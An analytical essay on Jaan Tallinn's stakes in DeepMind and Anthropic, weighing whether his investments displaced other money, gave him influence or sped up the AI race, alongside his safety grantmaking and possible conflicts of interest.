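Tallinn wants AI labs to stop training new models, yet he helped two of them get started. He has said he invested mainly to take places that would otherwise go to investors who ignore safety, and to have a voice in the labs' decisions. In April 2023 he told Semafor that he aimed "to displace money that doesn't care". In spring 2024 he gave both reasons to Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, and said he also tried not to speed the labs up.

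Safety-minded investors sometimes also defend their stakes by arguing that a shareholder learns early what a lab is doing and that the profits can pay for safety research. Tallinn did not rely on either argument in these interviews. The argument about profits still matters in his case, because he already gives tens of millions of dollars a year and his Anthropic shares could pay for far more.

Tallinn later told Semafor that "Plan A failed," complaining that people at the labs worried in private but publicly avoided doing anything about it. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should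 be doing such dangerous work.

A year later he gave Hsu the same reasons for investing, without saying that they had failed. He was still investing in AI companies, though he had delegated most of the work to a full-time team, presumably Metaplanet's. His regret in 2023 therefore seems to have been about how little the investments had achieved.

### Whether his money replaced other money

Suppose Tallinn invests an amount *I*, and other investors would have supplied a fraction *r* of it if he had stayed out. Then *rI* replaces other people's money and (1 − *r*)*I* is extra money for the lab. If he put $30 million into Anthropic's Series A, for instance, and *r* was 0.8, he displaced $24 million and added $6 million. (The amount he really invested is not public.)

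An investor who wants to displace other investors without speeding up the lab needs *r* to be close to 1. In that case, the lab would grow about as fast without him, and his investment only changes who owns some of the shares. If *r* is close to 0, his investment helps create a leading competitor in a race he fears.

For Anthropic, *r* was probably high. Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and the other investors in the round included Moskovitz and Schmidt, either of whom could have paid for all of it. Bankman-Fried led another round within a year, and Google had invested $300 million by April 2023. But Anthropic had no product in May 2021, and without Tallinn the founders might have lost some months finding another lead investor.

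Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, but Forbes.kz reported that Amodei approached Tallinn. Tallinn's agreement made more difference if Amodei was struggling to find a lead investor, but neither account shows that he was.

Tallinn may have made more difference at DeepMind. Few investors in 2011 took human-level AI seriously, so the founders had fewer potential backers. They did have Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, but it is unclear whether they would have covered Tallinn's share.

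Even if others would have paid, it could matter who held the shares. A lead investor who cared only about profit might have demanded a board seat or a veto over major decisions, and might later have resisted the creation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is the most plausible way that Tallinn's money did some good by displacing other money, but it is speculative, because no alternative lead investor is publicly known to have wanted such terms.

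Whatever commercial money Tallinn displaced in 2021, much more soon arrived. Anthropic's four financings between September 2025 and November 2026 raised about $226 billion, more than 1,800 times the Series A. Early money bought a much larger share of the company per dollar, but Tallinn could not keep out investors with ordinary commercial motives for long.

His condition about not speeding up the labs is hard to reconcile with his role in funding Anthropic. He told Hsu in 2024, "I'm always like a small investor," perhaps comparing himself with much larger investors such as Google and Amazon. But he led Anthropic's first round when the company was only months old, and invested again in its second.

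### What he has changed inside the labs

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board until Google bought the company, but no particular decision there is publicly credited to him. He has known Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, since about 2011. In a 2026 interview with Hsu, Tallinn said he was "pretty sure" that much of Hassabis's effort goes into navigating Google's internal politics. If even Hassabis has to work that hard to influence Google, a former DeepMind investor can expect little influence there.

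The best evidence that Tallinn influenced Anthropic concerns a board seat. He did not take the seat himself, but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's research institute and then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Moskovitz. Tallinn told Semafor that he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until May 2024. Moskovitz had invested in the same round and may also have wanted him there, so Tallinn's support was not necessarily decisive. It is also unclear what Muehlhauser's vote changed.

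Other evidence also suggests that his influence is limited. Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. When Hsu asked in 2024 whether he visited the company and yelled at Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try "because that wouldn't work". In 2026 Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, a very capable model. Tallinn answered "Not directly," explaining that each stakeholder has less voice as the company grows, and that events now move too fast for someone who lives elsewhere to follow. Hsu also mentioned an AI system's guess that Tallinn has a permanent observer's seat on the board, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it.

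Other investors have had similar trouble. Some complain that Amodei ignores even experienced technology leaders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. At a private meeting, a director proposed a campaign to promote AI's benefits in fields such as drug discovery, and Amodei refused on the spot. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees pension funds with about $7 million indirectly invested in Anthropic, asked the company to pause its stock-market listing, but it listed five weeks later. Levine argued that a company calling for slower AI development should be equally cautious about going public, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026).

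Amodei's independence weakens both of Tallinn's reasons for investing. If investors cannot influence him, a concerned investor gains little by holding a stake, and there is less reason to keep careless investors out because they can do little harm.

Tallinn might also have had access to the labs without investing in them. While Amodei was at OpenAI, Tallinn offered to fund the company's safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but he never invested. Those meetings show that a wealthy donor with expertise could already meet with a lab's staff and be heard, but not that anyone acted on what he said. Private advice rarely leaves a public record, so his influence at all three labs may have been larger than the evidence suggests.

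### Whether he helped to speed up the race

Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, himself worried in 2023 that founding Anthropic was "proliferation". The history of the leading labs gives his worry some support. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would dominate advanced AI after buying DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Both groups added a competitor while hoping to be more responsible than the lab before them.

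In his 2026 interview with Hsu, Tallinn said that a lab with a capable new model needs to release it quickly to attract revenue and investment. Its managers also want to use each model to help build the next, he said, because otherwise their rivals will get ahead. He said AI companies "don't really have much free will". If he is right, a lab founded with better intentions would face the same pressures.

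Moskovitz has reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic, which both men backed. He told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He said that Anthropic and every other leading lab should slow down. He had been an observer on Anthropic's board, where he could make the same case to its directors.

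Defenders of Anthropic can reply that OpenAI and Google would have raced anyway. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. OpenAI set off the commercial rush by launching ChatGPT in November 2022. This is a good defence of Anthropic's conduct in its first two years, but a weaker one now that Anthropic has some of the strongest models and its rivals have to keep up.

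A safety-minded lab might also make restraint easier for others. Tallinn called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not regulate themselves, and hoped it would relieve the pressure on competitors. He also noted that the heads of the two labs he had backed, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of DeepMind, had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. Governments may find a warning more persuasive from someone who builds the technology.

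Anthropic has slowed AI down overall only if holding back, and persuading others to do so, delays dangerous AI by more than its competing speeds it up. Nobody has measured either effect. Its announced delays so far amount to weeks or months, so a speed-up of even one year would outweigh them, unless its safety research makes the resulting AI much less dangerous or its advocacy leads to laws that bind everyone. Tallinn's share of the responsibility or credit depends on *r*. If others would have funded Anthropic at the same time and on the same terms, he deserves little of either.

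### What he has given away

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose among applicants. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and the donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. Software then simulates allocating each dollar where its estimated value is highest. The donors make the final decisions.

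Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. The recipients include METR and Epoch AI, which study what AI models can do, and Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. AI safety is the fund's main cause, but its exact share is unclear because the fund also supports other work on humanity's long-term survival.

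In 2020 Tallinn pledged to make a minimum amount of grants every year until 2024. He tied the minimum to the cryptocurrency ether, at 20,000 times its lowest price that year. His own yearly overviews give these figures:

| Year | Pledged minimum | Grants funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23.8m | $44m |
| 2024 | $42m | $51m |

Tallinn exceeded his pledge in both years. The formula suggests he expected to pay for the grants largely from cryptocurrency. He has had little chance to sell Anthropic shares, so his gains on them have probably paid for little safety work so far. The sale of DeepMind may have paid for some.

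The grants are large for this field but small compared with his Anthropic stake. The $51 million he gave in 2024 is about 0.3% of the $16.7 billion his Anthropic shares were worth at the close on 20 November 2026. The fall in the share price that day cost him, on paper, about ten times the total he has helped direct through the fund.

In the 2026 interview with Hsu, Tallinn agreed that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on AI safety research, compared with about $1 trillion on building AI infrastructure and training models. If he could sell his whole stake for $16.7 billion, he could match that safety spending for more than 16 years. This may be the strongest defence of his investment, though he did not offer it as a reason.

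The money might buy less safety than the comparison suggests. Tallinn told Hsu in 2024 that almost every advance in safety research quickly helps make AI more capable. For example, researchers who understand a model better can make it cheaper to run or improve its performance. A donor who doubled the budget for safety research could therefore also speed up AI development.

Partly for this reason, Tallinn has changed what he funds. In 2023 he told Semafor that governments should cap the computing power used to train a model. He has since supported efforts to shape legislation, but said in 2026 that these had made little progress with the current US administration, so he was shifting to building popular demand for rules. A cap would also have to be low to have much effect. Dina reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in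 California's frontier AI law.

No known pledge covers Tallinn's Anthropic shares, so whether to give them away is his decision. His record makes it likely that he will give away a great deal. Anthropic's seven co-founders, by contrast, have promised to give away most of their wealth, Lichtenberg reports. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it.

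### Whether he profits from the alarm

The writer Kevin Bass (2026) accuses Anthropic and its backers of building a "regulatory capture machine". He focuses on Good Ventures Foundation, which Moskovitz funds. He writes that it holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and pays for much of the AI safety field, including METR, which Amodei has suggested as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. The foundation also supports organisations that fund journalism about the dangers of AI. In Bass's view, both the people who warn about AI and those who would evaluate the models depend on Anthropic's success.

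Some of this charge applies to Tallinn too, since he owns Anthropic shares and his grants have gone to METR. An evaluator whose donors would lose billions if a model failed its tests has a conflict of interest that it should disclose. Bass shows that such an incentive exists, but he would need an example of METR softening a result to show that the money had affected its work. Tallinn had also been funding AI risk research for more than a decade before Anthropic existed, so he did not take up the cause to protect these shares.

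Investors disagree about whether warnings about AI's dangers raise a lab's valuation. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), some said Anthropic's warnings attract useful attention before a stock market listing. Others feared the warnings could prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting existing shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, worried much more about operational or security failures that would cost money than about the end of humanity.

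A halt to training would be much worse for shareholders than bad publicity. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted being unhappy with the idea. The moratorium Tallinn is asking for would come close to that outcome, although Anthropic could still sell access to its existing models.

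Suppose a moratorium would halve the share price, while milder rules that burden smaller competitors would raise it by 10%. By this rough calculation, Tallinn would lose about $8.4 billion from a moratorium and gain about $1.7 billion from the milder rules. He would expect to profit from his campaign only if it were at least five times as likely to produce the milder rules as the moratorium. That is quite possible, because governments often answer drastic demands with modest laws. The campaign would still be a strange way to make money, since he could argue for the milder rules directly and avoid the risk of a halt.

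The opposite conflict may be more serious. A shareholder with billions at stake has a reason to believe that the company is careful, to excuse its part in the race, and to delay breaking with it publicly. Tallinn's public forecasts have not become milder as his stake has grown, but he still singles out Anthropic for praise. He might praise it because it really is the most careful lab, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is the reason or whether he is being loyal to an investment. If he gave the shares to a nonprofit, as Moskovitz did, he would no longer profit from them personally, though a charity that relied on them would still have an interest in Anthropic's success.
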